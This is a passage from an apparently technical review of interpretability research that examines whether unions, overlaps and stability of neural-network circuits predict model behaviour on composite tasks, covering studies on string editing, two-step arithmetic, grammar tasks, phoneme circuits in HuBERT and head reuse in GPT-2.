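These results don't show whether the reverse circuit in particular contributed to echo. Judging from the circuits' sizes and overlaps, the five unions each keep about 22% to 28% of the activations, far less than the whole network but more than any of the circuits they combine. Mondorf and colleagues report no comparison with random masks of equal size.

A fair comparison for repeat ∪ reverse would keep repeat's averages and add random activations to the repeat circuit until it grows from 20% of the network to 28%. If a hundred such masks scored near 6% on echo, the jump to 78% could be attributed to the reverse circuit. If many of them scored 60% or 70%, most of the gain would come from the increase in size. A third comparison would add components from the shift circuit instead, to test whether any real circuit would produce a similar gain.

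A two-string circuit can do tasks it wasn't fitted to without any union. For example, the prepend circuit, the largest of all, gets 88% on remove_second and 64% on append. Size can't fully explain this, because the append circuit is nearly as large (34% against 39%) but gets only 3% on remove_second.

Selection is also a problem, because Mondorf and colleagues show unions for only five of the 15 possible pairs of one-string circuits. They give no rule for predicting that repeat and reverse would yield echo, or that swap and reverse would yield shift. The results establish that a union can behave in ways its parts don't, but someone who had only the ten circuits could not have predicted these behaviours.

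### The missing nested test

Echo is also the wrong kind of target for a test of composition. It isn't made out of repeat and reverse. It is another single operation, on the same level as those two, and the model learned it directly. A composite task would be one such as "reverse echo A B C", which requires the model to echo the string and then reverse the result. (A later study that joins phoneme circuits into a syllable classifier does use a target that contains both parts.)

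PCFG SET makes this experiment easy to set up. The echo step turns A B C into A B C C, and the reverse step turns that into C C B A. Each likely mistake gives a different output, so the answer would show what the union had done:

| Output for "reverse echo A B C" | What the union did |
|---|---|
| C C B A | Both steps in the right order |
| C B A A | Both steps in the wrong order |
| C B A | Reverse only |
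| A B C C | Echo only |

Reverse and swap would be a less useful pair because they give the same result in either order (A B C D becomes A C B D both ways), so they can't show whether a circuit tracks the order of the operations.

The published numbers allow several forecasts of accuracy on "reverse echo". Multiplying the full model's accuracies on reverse and echo gives 0.989 × 0.999, or about 99%. Multiplying the accuracies of the two separate circuits gives 0.96 × 0.93, or 89%. The union reverse ∪ echo gets 80% on reverse but only 6% on echo, for a product of 5%. If the full model does well on "reverse echo", which is likely since it trained on combinations, a union that fails would predict its behaviour less well than multiplying the separate accuracies. The union in the opposite order, echo ∪ reverse, might do much better on echo, so the researcher would have to choose between the two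 orders before looking at the results.

With that choice, neither set of averages comes from prompts containing both instructions, a problem that does not show up with single operations. Averages from "reverse echo" prompts would be more suitable, but collecting them would mean using the composite task to build the circuit that is supposed to predict behaviour on it.

A full version of the experiment would cover all 20 ordered pairs of different one-string operations, leaving out copy because it changes nothing. For each pair, the researcher would write down a forecast, then run the full model, both individual circuits, the union in each order and a set of random masks on the same nested prompts. The most useful pairs would be those where the full model falls well short of the product of its accuracies on the two operations, since only there can circuits improve on the full model.

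Even this would use combinations the model already knows. To make them new, the researcher would have to retrain the model without any prompt that contains both echo and reverse, which would make failures more likely. *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2021) describes transformers as generally good on a random split of this dataset but worse on the splits that test longer nesting and systematic recombination, because they tend to learn mappings that ignore the compositional structure. The retraining would also take little compute. Mondorf and colleagues used about 12 GPU hours to train their base models and roughly 4,700 to fit masks, including failed runs and the search for good settings.

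## Two-step arithmetic and the circuits of its steps

The string-editing study ran its unions, but never on a nested task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a composite task that does contain both of its parts, with arithmetic problems like (61 − 45) × 45. They compared the union of the two steps' circuits with the circuit found directly on the composite, but they never ran the union by itself.

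Each composite problem is an addition or subtraction followed by a multiplication or division. The prompt asks for only the final answer, so the model can't write down the intermediate result. The main model was Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 24 layers. Before any fine-tuning, it got 46.9% of additions and subtractions right with numbers up to 100, and 39.75% of multiplications and divisions. Multiplying these two accuracies gives a forecast of about 19% for the composite task, but the model solved 0.9%.

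### Scoring an edge

Ablating every edge in turn would take one run of the model per edge. Wang, Hu and colleagues instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates all the effects from a few runs. It starts from a clean prompt and a corrupted one with a different answer. The score of an edge is

score = |(corrupted activation − clean activation) · average gradient|

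where the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes. The average covers five points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one.

Hanna and colleagues, who introduced the method, added the averaging because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. Suppose an edge's activation differs by 2 between the two prompts, and the gradients at the five points are 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The older method used only the last gradient, taken at the clean input, so it would score the edge at zero. The average gradient is 0.4, which gives a score of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

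Wang, Hu and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. On most single tasks, these circuits had a faithfulness above 80%, even before fine-tuning, when the model got most answers wrong. A circuit also scores as faithful when it reproduces the model's mistakes. This matters for the composite task because the researchers don't specify whether they compared circuits from before or after fine-tuning. If they compared those from before, the composite's circuit came from a model that fails more than 99% of the time.

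### Counting shared edges

To compare two circuits, they took the k highest-scoring edges of each and counted how many were in both:

| Circuits compared | k = 100 | k = 500 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and composite | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

These overlaps are far above chance. Pythia-1.4B has about 230,000 edges, counted as for GPT-2 small, so two random sets of 1,000 would share about four. Cutting both lists to the same length also prevents the union's larger size from increasing the overlap. However, 530 of the composite's top 1,000 edges are missing from the union's top 1,000.

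Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the union approximates the composite's circuit, because the two have the highest overlap in the table. But the other two rows compare single-task circuits with each other, so the table doesn't show how much one step's circuit overlaps with the composite's. If the multiplication/division circuit alone shared 460 of the top 1,000 edges with the composite's circuit, the union would have added only ten shared edges.

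One reason to suspect something like this is that, in the researchers' examples, the corrupted composite changes only the last number, so that (43 − 7) × 21 becomes (43 − 7) × 88. Pythia's activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so everything it computes over "(43 − 7) ×" is identical in the two runs and contributes nothing to any edge's score. If the model computes 36 at the closing bracket, this method can't detect it. The subtraction can affect the scores only through what happens from the last number onwards, which favours edges involved in the second step.

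The single-step circuits also come from a different contrast, in which the corrupted prompt changes the operation, for example from multiplication to division. Their edges respond to the operation, while the composite's edges respond to the value of a number. This difference, rather than composition, may explain some of the 530 missing edges.

### Choosing layers to train

The second test used circuits to guide fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each layer. A number called the rank limits how complex each addition can be. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared a task's circuit before and after fine-tuning, found the five layers whose edges changed most, and gave those layers rank 32 and the rest rank 8. They then trained the model on the composite:

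| How the five layers were chosen | Trainable parameters (% of model) | Accuracy on the composite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Composite's circuit | 0.72 | 67.2 |
| Union of the steps' circuits | 0.72 | 65.5 |
| At random | 0.72 | 62.3 |
| No choice, rank 32 everywhere | 1.75 | 64.7 |
| No choice, rank 16 everywhere | 0.88 | 61.1 |

The union beat the best standard setting by 0.8 points with about two fifths of the trainable parameters. The union is a useful shortcut because finding the composite task's own circuit in this way requires fine-tuning on that task first.

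The union gained 3.2 points over the random choice of layers, which is the fairest control. That is about two thirds of what the composite's circuit gained. The researchers report no measure of spread, and there are 42,504 ways to choose five layers from 24, so it is hard to tell how unusual this gain is. The most informative controls are again missing, namely layers chosen with one step's circuit or with the circuit for an unrelated task. Across the addition and subtraction tasks, the edges that changed most were concentrated in the middle layers. If the circuits for most arithmetic tasks select similar layers, the number-sequence circuit might have done as well as the union.

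A list of five layers is also a very coarse summary of a circuit, since two circuits with no edges in common can produce the same list. The list predicts where extra training capacity will help, not how the model behaves on the composite task. In the study, with rank 32 everywhere, separately fine-tuned models reached 97.4% on additions and subtractions up to 100 and 96.25% on multiplications and divisions. The product of these accuracies is 94%, but the model trained on the composite task reached 64.7%. The overlap counts gave no reason to expect a shortfall that large.

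So the conclusion that combined circuits "effectively represent" the composite's circuit is too strong. The evidence supports the narrower claim that edges that matter for the steps often matter for the composite too, and can be used to choose reasonable layers to train. Running the union on the composite, with everything else ablated, would have tested the stronger claim directly.

### Why overlap is a poor substitute

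Hanna and colleagues had already warned that "measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness". Their older and newer scoring methods both found circuits that shared most nodes with reference circuits, but the newer method's circuits were more faithful.

High overlap may not be a sign that two tasks are related. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used EAP-IG on Gemma-2 models and found that any two tasks' circuits shared most of their components, with an IoU between 0.62 and 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and for completing a sentence with the right name had identical components. Edges usually overlap less than components, but the result shows why overlap between two tasks' circuits should be compared with overlap with an unrelated task's circuit. A union of circuits can also handle a mixture of tasks much more easily than a chain of them, because no example in a mixture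 needs both tasks and so nothing has to connect them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on datasets that mixed two tasks, and 88 to 99% of the edges it found belonged to at least one of the separate circuits.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, looked directly at what a union leaves out. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. A single-rule task might be to prove "p and q" from proofs of p and q, and a composite might be to prove "(p and q) or r" when only p and q have proofs. They define the bridge fraction as the share of the composite's circuit that lies outside the union of its parts' circuits:

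bridge fraction = |composite − union of parts| / |composite|

In a model with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, they ablated all of these bridge nodes. Accuracy on the five composites fell from between 97.5 and 100% to between 29.5 and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. The model therefore had components that it needed for some composites and hardly at all for the parts, and no union of the parts' circuits would contain them. (When Sheng and Fu compared bridge nodes with other nodes matched for layer, type and score, the bridge nodes were more specific to the composite on some tasks but not others.)

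Their other result counts against treating overlap as a sign of success. The models that did best on composites, with accuracies of 68% and 78%, had bridge fractions of 0.34 and 0.16. In models with other training histories, the fraction was at most 0.054, so the union covered nearly all of the composite's circuit, yet their average accuracy was 33% at best. The comparison rests on only two successful training conditions, and the weaker models also had larger circuits, which overlap more by chance. Still, a union can cover almost all of a composite's circuit in a model that is bad at the composite, and Pythia was very bad at it before fine-tuning.

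Low overlap is also hard to interpret. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) applied EAP-IG to ten tasks in five newer models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most pairs of circuits shared few edges, but the pairs varied much more in how well one task's circuit performed the other task than in how much they overlapped. They suggest that a few shared edges may account for much of this performance, so counting edges would understate their importance.

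Kisako and colleagues compared a circuit for calculating expressions like 2 × 1 + 3 with one for naming the part to calculate first, as in "The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is". A person needs the second skill to do the first task, but neither circuit could fully do the other's task, although Llama-3.1-8B got 96% of the calculations and 99.8% of the ordering questions right. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models calculate several terms at once or rely on a collection of rules of thumb, rather than parsing an expression and then working through it. If Pythia does something similar with (61 − 45) × 45, it may never compute 16, and a union built from the steps a person would take would combine the wrong parts.

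### Forecasting from stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tried to forecast generalization without combining circuits. Sun reasons that a model with one general method for a task should use the same circuit on every version of it. If the circuit changes from one version to the next, the model probably has several partial methods and may fail where none of them applies.

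Sun gives every edge a score instead of keeping some and dropping the rest:

c(e) = average of (loss with edge e ablated − loss of the intact model)

The full set of scores is a "soft circuit", which Sun estimates with EAP-IG. Sun then divides the task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and finds a soft circuit for each. The similarity of two soft circuits is the rank correlation between their scores, which is 1 if they rank all the edges in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A model's stability is the average similarity over pairs of subtasks, weighted by how often each subtask occurs. If the task can be divided in several ways, the stability is the lowest of these averages.

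The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B on additions of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which makes 64 subtasks. With a similarity threshold of 0.6, the soft circuits fell into roughly five families. Additions with the longer number first were in a different family from those with the longer number second, and additions of equally long numbers formed a family of their own. Since a + b = b + a, a model with a general method should not care about the order. Sun therefore expected accuracy to depend on it, and in some cases it did:

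| Digits in the two numbers | Shorter number first (%) | Longer number first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 58 | 79 |
| 2 and 6 | 47 | 70 |
| 3 and 8 | 33 | 34 |

The last row is a problem for the forecast because its two orders are also in different families, but their accuracy is almost the same. Sun gives no figure for how closely circuit similarity tracks accuracy across all the pairs. The equal-length family fits the forecast better. The model got 67% on two six-digit numbers, 22% on a six-digit and a seven-digit number, and 48% on two seven-digit numbers.

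Sun argues that, within a family, accuracy should fall predictably as the model repeats the same simple additions. A curve fits the equal-length family almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), but it has three adjustable constants and eight points, all measured beforehand. The simple version of the argument, which has no adjustable constants, predicts accuracy poorly. The model gets 95% on single digits. By Sun's count, adding two two-digit numbers takes at least four single-digit additions, which gives 0.95⁴, or 81%, but the model got 94%. For two eight-digit numbers, counting one addition per digit gives 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, but the model got 22%.

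The second experiment tested Phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Boolean expressions. In expressions made only of "not", "True" and "False", extra brackets never change the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy dropped by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. The circuits again differed, but accuracy held steady. Sun counts this as a success because expressions with and without brackets ought to need different processing here. That is reasonable, but it means that a change of circuit predicts failure only if the researcher already knows the circuit should have stayed the same.

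Sun also found that chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning, raised both accuracy and stability on sports questions in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The "subtasks" here were random fifths of the dataset. As Sun acknowledges, this measures how much the estimated circuit varies between samples, which is different from testing composition.

### Two kinds of forecast

A union of circuits can be run as a network, so it can give an accuracy for a particular composite, such as 55% on (61 − 45) × 45. Low stability is a general sign that a model's method is patchy, but there is no scale for converting a correlation of 0.5 into an accuracy. Stability also depends on the whole ranking of 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B, so reordering edges that hardly matter affects it as much as the same reordering among the most important ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues' overlap counts have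 the opposite weakness, because they ignore everything below the cutoff.

Neither study fixed a forecast in advance. Wang, Hu and colleagues had a network that could have produced a numerical forecast, but they didn't run it. Sun extracted circuits from all 64 kinds of addition, including those whose failures the circuits were meant to predict. A stricter version of Sun's study would extract circuits only from additions of numbers with up to four digits, use them to predict which longer additions the model will get wrong, and then test the model on the longer additions. Its predictions would also have to be more accurate than simply assuming that longer additions are harder.

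Stability could still help decide whether a union is worth trying. A union assumes that the model multiplies 16 by 45 in the same way whether the prompt contains 16 or the model has to compute it from 61 − 45. Someone could test this by scoring edges on both prompts, making the same change to the last number in each, and comparing the rankings. If the rankings differed greatly, the circuit found on multiplication alone would be the wrong part to put in the union.

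## Joining phoneme circuits into a syllable classifier

In the string-editing study, every union lost accuracy on both of its original tasks. Two later studies did much better by joining standalone circuits, which still work when everything outside them is set to zero. One joined pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small, and the other joined dozens from a speech model.

### Circuits that run alone

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, introduced DiscoGP, a method that learns two masks together. One mask covers the model's weights and the other covers the edges between its components. Training minimises a loss with three terms:

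loss = mismatch with the full model + λ₁ × distance of the leftover network from even guessing + λ₂ × expected size of the masks

The middle term is meant to make the circuit complete. The loss stays high if the network can still do the task without the circuit, which pushes the search to include backup mechanisms that a circuit could omit and still be faithful.

For the name-completion task, DiscoGP found a circuit with 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges that answered every question correctly by itself. ACDC, an earlier method that removes edges one at a time, found a circuit with 2.45% of the edges, but it scored only 51.6% when all other edges were set to zero. Guessing scores 50%. Yu and colleagues think circuits like this one depend on information that remains after mean ablation, which replaces edges' values with averages. The cosine similarity between the normal values and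 those averages was 0.88 to 0.95 (1 means they point in the same direction), compared with less than 0.6 for random values.

### Fifteen unions in GPT-2

The union test used six grammar tasks from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is correct and the other has a single error. Given "Raymond is selling this", for example, the model should prefer "sketch" to "sketches". Two of the tasks concern pronouns such as "herself", and four concern nouns that follow words like "this" and "those". Yu and colleagues joined all 15 pairs of circuits and tested each union on its two original tasks. The averages below are over the five unions that contain each circuit (accuracy in %):

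| Task | Circuit alone | Average in unions | Worst union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 99.0 | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| Pronoun number | 100 | 89.9 | 80.3 |
| Noun number | 94.7 | 95.9 | 92.3 |
| Noun number, irregular noun | 95.3 | 95.5 | 90.5 |
| Noun number, with adjective | 96.0 | 92.5 | 90.3 |
| Noun number, with adjective and irregular noun | 95.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |

Joining circuits lowered accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points overall, and 26 of the 30 scores fell. The union of the pronoun-number and irregular-noun circuits had the largest loss, from 100% to 80.3% on pronouns, but its accuracy on irregular nouns rose from 95.3% to 100%. Yu and colleagues give no rule that would have predicted either change.

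These losses are small beside those in the string-editing study, where one union cut accuracy on reversing from 96% to 10%. Several factors could explain the difference, though nobody has varied them separately. Zero ablation leaves no averages from one task to interfere with the other. The circuits are small, with at most 1.6% of the weights and 6.2% of the edges. The scoring is also more lenient, because the model only has to choose between two words. Its probabilities can shift a good deal before the answer changes, whereas a string-editing answer is wrong if a single symbol is wrong.

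Yu and colleagues suggest that unions might also perform more complex tasks, but they tested them only on the original tasks. Their dataset includes a task that combines two others. One circuit handles an adjective before the noun, another handles irregular nouns, and the last task in the table needs both ("Some waiters broke this lost", followed by "foot" or "feet"). Running the union of those two circuits on that task would be a fair test, provided that each circuit also ran on it alone, because a circuit that matches "this" with a singular noun might choose "foot" without the other circuit.

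The result could also depend on which circuits the search happened to return. Chen and colleagues used a modified DiscoGP to find two name-completion circuits that were both perfectly accurate but had an IoU of only 4.1%.

### Why plain union failed for phonemes

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) extended the idea from pairs of circuits to dozens. They found a circuit for each of 39 phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) in HuBERT, a transformer that converts recorded speech into activations that other programs can use. They aimed to join these circuits into a system that transcribes whole syllables, which no single circuit can do.

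Plain union did not work well here, partly because the masks interfered with each other. Suppose a unit has two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights of 2 and −3. Circuit A keeps only the first weight, so the unit outputs 2. Circuit B keeps only the second, so it outputs −3. The union keeps both weights, so the unit outputs −1. Although the union contains all of circuit A, every component that reads this unit now receives −1 instead of 2.

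The other problem was that denser circuits dominated the union. For example, circuit A might keep 80,000 of a layer's million weights and circuit B 20,000. If they overlap only by chance, they share about 1,600 weights and their union has 98,400. The union adds 18,400 weights to A, about one for every four of its own, and 78,400 to B, almost four for each of its own. A therefore runs in conditions close to those in which the search found it, while B runs among far more of A's weights than its own.

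Wei and colleagues correct for this by scaling circuits according to their density. The simplest such scaling would be inversely proportional to density. In the example, A keeps 8% of the weights and B keeps 2%, so B's scaling factor would be four times A's, which makes density times scaling factor equal for both (0.08 × 1 = 0.02 × 4).

Plain union also gets worse as circuits are added because it covers more of the network. If 15 unrelated circuits each keep 5% of a network, their union covers 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54% of it. With 39 circuits it covers 86%. Real circuits overlap more than unrelated ones, so their unions would be smaller, but a union of many circuits still grows towards the whole network.

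### Checking every merge

Scaling alone doesn't guarantee that a merge will work, so the algorithm tests each one on labelled recordings. It accepts a merge only if no member circuit loses more than 0.02 in F1, a score that combines two properties of a detector. Precision (P) is the share of its detections that are right, and recall (R) is the share of real cases that it detects:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

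A detector with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.80 has an F1 of 0.847. If a merge lowered its recall to 0.76 and left its precision unchanged, its F1 would fall by 0.023 to 0.824, so the algorithm would reject the merge. The procedure is greedy: it decides on each merge in turn instead of searching for the best overall combination.

The order of the merges also matters. A linear schedule joins two circuits, then adds the others one at a time. A balanced tree joins circuits in pairs, then joins the pairs, and so on. Both need 14 merges to combine 15 vowel circuits, but the first two circuits in the linear schedule go through all 14, while no circuit in the tree goes through more than four.

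This means the tree requires fewer tests, because every merge requires a test of every circuit in it. For 15 circuits, the linear schedule requires 2 + 3 + … + 15 = 119 tests, and the tree requires 59. For N circuits, the number of tests grows in proportion to N log N for the tree and roughly with N² for the linear schedule.

Using fewer merges could also limit the total loss in F1. If the algorithm measures each loss against the previous step, a circuit could lose 0.02 at every merge and still pass every check. Its F1 could then fall by 0.28 over fourteen merges, but by only 0.08 over four.

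The results for choosing among 15 vowels fit this account:

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Separate circuits, no merging | 82.3 |
| Merged in a balanced tree | 81.8 |
| Merged linearly | 77.9 |
| Full model | 86.4 |

The tree lost half a point and the linear schedule lost 4.4 points. With plain unions and zero ablation, the order of merging could not have made any difference. The merged network therefore depends on the procedure as well as the circuits, and someone who had the 15 masks but didn't know the schedule could not predict it.

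### What the vowel scores are worth

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) adapts DiscoGP to HuBERT and tests it on syllables recorded by 20 English speakers, with 15 vowels and 24 consonants. A small classifier trained on the frozen HuBERT's activations got 86.4% of vowels right on the training recordings and 79.8% on the test recordings. The 86.4% given for the full model therefore appears to be its training accuracy. The tree-merged circuits score almost five points below that figure, but they would be two points above the full model's test accuracy.

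A part of a model can outperform the whole because fitting a mask is a form of training, which Wei and colleagues compare to fine-tuning in this companion study. A single circuit they fitted directly to the 15-vowel task reached 89.2% on the test recordings with 7.6% of the weights and 3.3% of the edges. That beat both the frozen model and a version of HuBERT whose top two layers they had fine-tuned, which got 82.5%. A circuit found with a fixed random classifier still got 88%, so the small classifier on top doesn't explain the result.

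The single circuit for all the vowels scored 7.4 points higher than the tree of single-vowel circuits. If the two studies' figures are comparable, 6.9 points of that gap existed before the single-vowel circuits were merged. Merging preserved what those circuits could do, but splitting the task among them seems to have reduced performance.

A control in the companion study further limits what vowel accuracy can show about HuBERT. The researchers fitted masks to a network with the same architecture but random weights and a random classifier, and got 77.3% vowel accuracy on the test recordings, where guessing would get about 7%. A single mask on random weights therefore did about as well as the linear merge of circuits from the trained model. The trained model had a much clearer advantage on consonants, with 79.4% against 57.4%, so those circuits do seem to draw on something HuBERT learned.

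### From phonemes to syllables

The final system in *CircuitTree* transcribes open syllables, which end in a vowel, such as "ba". Its circuits share 99.5% of their components, and it got 64.8% of syllables right, compared with 66.0% for a version whose circuits share nothing. If any of 24 consonants can come before any of 15 vowels, there are 360 possible syllables, and guessing would get about 0.3% right.

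This is impressive engineering, because the circuits share almost all of their components with a loss of 1.2 points, and the system does something that no phoneme circuit can do alone. But a separate gating circuit and a fixed template, rather than the merged masks, combine the consonant and vowel into a syllable. That step comes from the design, much as Shi and colleagues decided by hand how an addition circuit's output would reach a multiplication circuit. The merged circuits only have to recognise their own phonemes in each other's presence, which is the least demanding kind of composition.

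The scores look like those of two separate classifiers, one for vowels and one for consonants. If vowels are right 81.8% of the time and vowel and consonant errors are independent, a syllable accuracy of 64.8% would require consonants to be right 79% of the time. The single consonant circuit in the companion study got 79.4%. The comparison is rough, because that circuit also handled consonants at the ends of syllables and was not part of the merged system. Still, multiplying the two accuracies gives about the observed syllable accuracy without any information about which components the circuits share.

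Other evidence also suggests that one small circuit can often handle two tasks. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a search in Llama-3.1-8B on an even mixture of two tasks, addition and remembering which object was in which box, kept 5% of the edges, the same share as searches on each task alone. The mixture circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the boxes, compared with 0.60 for the circuit found on boxes alone. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks did not share a single mechanism.

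That search had examples of both tasks while it was choosing edges. A plain union combines masks from separate searches, each run without examples of the other task. *CircuitTree* partly makes up for this by checking the members' F1 after each merge and rejecting combinations that harm them. Because the algorithm keeps only the merges that pass, the merged system behaves much like the separate circuits, but its final scores don't show that anyone could have predicted from the masks which merges would pass.

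The same procedure could provide a real test of prediction. Before each merge, a researcher could use the circuits' densities and overlap to forecast whether every member will stay within the 0.02 limit, and compare the forecast with the result. The researcher would have to choose the forecasting rule using some merges, such as those among vowels, and test it on others, such as those among consonants. The rule would also have to be more accurate than forecasting the same outcome for every merge, pass or fail, based on which was more common among the vowels.

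Even an accurate rule of this kind would predict the behaviour of the merged network, not that of HuBERT. HuBERT has no syllable output, so a researcher would have to train a classifier to get one. The accuracy of that output would depend partly on the classifier, so the study can't show whether the phoneme circuits predict what the full model does with syllables.

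## What it shows when two tasks share components

Research has shown that circuits can share components without sharing a subroutine, and that they can do the same computation with few components in common. This weakens the case for using intersections to predict behaviour on new tasks, which one earlier study had made look promising. The idea was that the intersection of two tasks' circuits should contain any subroutine both tasks depend on, and that a researcher who knew what the shared part did could predict how it would behave in a new task that also needed it.

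### Copying names and copying colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared name completion with a task that looks quite different. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of one of them. They traced influence backwards from the output of GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and found that it does the two tasks in similar steps:

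| Step | Name completion | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some heads detect the repeated name | Mostly the same heads detect the repeated object |
| 2 | Inhibition heads signal which name to ignore | Content gatherer heads signal which object the question is about |
| 3 | Mover heads copy the other name to the output | Mostly the same mover heads copy the object's colour |

The two circuits had 25 attention heads in common. Name completion also used three inhibition heads and a "negative mover", which makes the word it attends to less likely. The colour task used three content gatherers instead. The IoU was therefore 25/32, or 78%. Circuits in this model don't always overlap this much. Of the 18 components in a circuit for choosing a plausible end year, only three were in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit.

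On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and gave the mover heads no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

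The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so 93.7% doesn't measure hidden ability. The change in the mover heads is better evidence of reuse. In name completion, inhibition heads turn the mover heads away from the wrong name. If the same mechanism works for colours, the intervention should turn the mover heads away from the wrong colours. Their attention to wrong colours did fall, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, so the name-completion circuit correctly predicted how components would interact in the colour task.

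However, all four adjusted heads are in the difference between the two circuits, not the intersection. Taking the union wouldn't have repaired the model either, because the full model already contains both circuits. The heads were present and active but attending to the wrong words.

### The same heads with new connections

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) kept the task but changed the prompts so that the right name is repeated as well as the wrong one, as in "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". A circuit that only rules out repeated names should fail on these prompts, but GPT-2 small still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one about 89% of the time.

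They ran the original 26-head circuit on these prompts, then looked for new circuits that matched the model better. The table gives the margin by which the right name outscores the wrong one:

| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Mean ablation makes the original circuit do better than the model on the new prompts, so the circuit is unfaithful. Its heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second mention of the wrong name. Averages replace everything else, including the repetition of the right name. The circuit therefore always suppresses the wrong name, while the full model has to distinguish between two repeated names.

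Each new circuit contains all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. It adds ten edges for each extra mention of the right name, so the edge overlap is 92% with two mentions and 85% with three. (The researchers built the new circuits by adding paths to the old one, which favours high overlap, but a search over all the model's heads also pointed to the same ones.)

The original circuit lies entirely inside the new ones, so its intersection with them is the original circuit itself. A forecast based on this intersection would have predicted no loss of margin when the prompt mentioned the right name three times instead of once, but the model lost almost two thirds of its margin. The forecast would have failed because 20 edges were missing, even though all 26 heads were right.

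### Different heads in other models

Merullo and colleagues also listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output for each task in larger versions of GPT-2. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten name-completion heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role on colour prompts, four as movers and one as a negative mover. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more paths through the network, so two tasks can use the same method without using the same heads.

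A head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to whether a task depends on it. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected heads by what they attend to, then ablated them in three models with about a billion active parameters each. In Pythia 1B, ablating the five heads that looked most like name movers raised accuracy on name completion by 7 percentage points, while ablating heads that attend to the previous word lowered it by 82 points. The most important heads were inhibition-type heads in OLMo 1B and name-mover-type heads in OLMoE 1B-7B. A pattern of reuse found in GPT-2 may therefore not hold in another model, even for the same two tasks.

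### Components that every task needs

A component may be in two circuits because the tasks share a method, or because nearly everything the model does requires it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this with six tasks and five models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers measured two properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur from one example of the task to the next. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does:

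specificity gap for task A = drop in accuracy on A when A's circuit is ablated − average drop on A when another task's circuit is ablated

They did this at two levels of detail. Circuits at the component level consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Those at the neuron level consist of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. In the table, a part "recurs" if it is in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples:

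| | Component level | Neuron level |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap, circuits found with EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, circuits found with relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, removing another task's component-level circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. The neuron-level circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across examples, and ablating the neuron-level circuit for name completion didn't change accuracy on that task. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features (directions in activation space that a second network learns to pick out) were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

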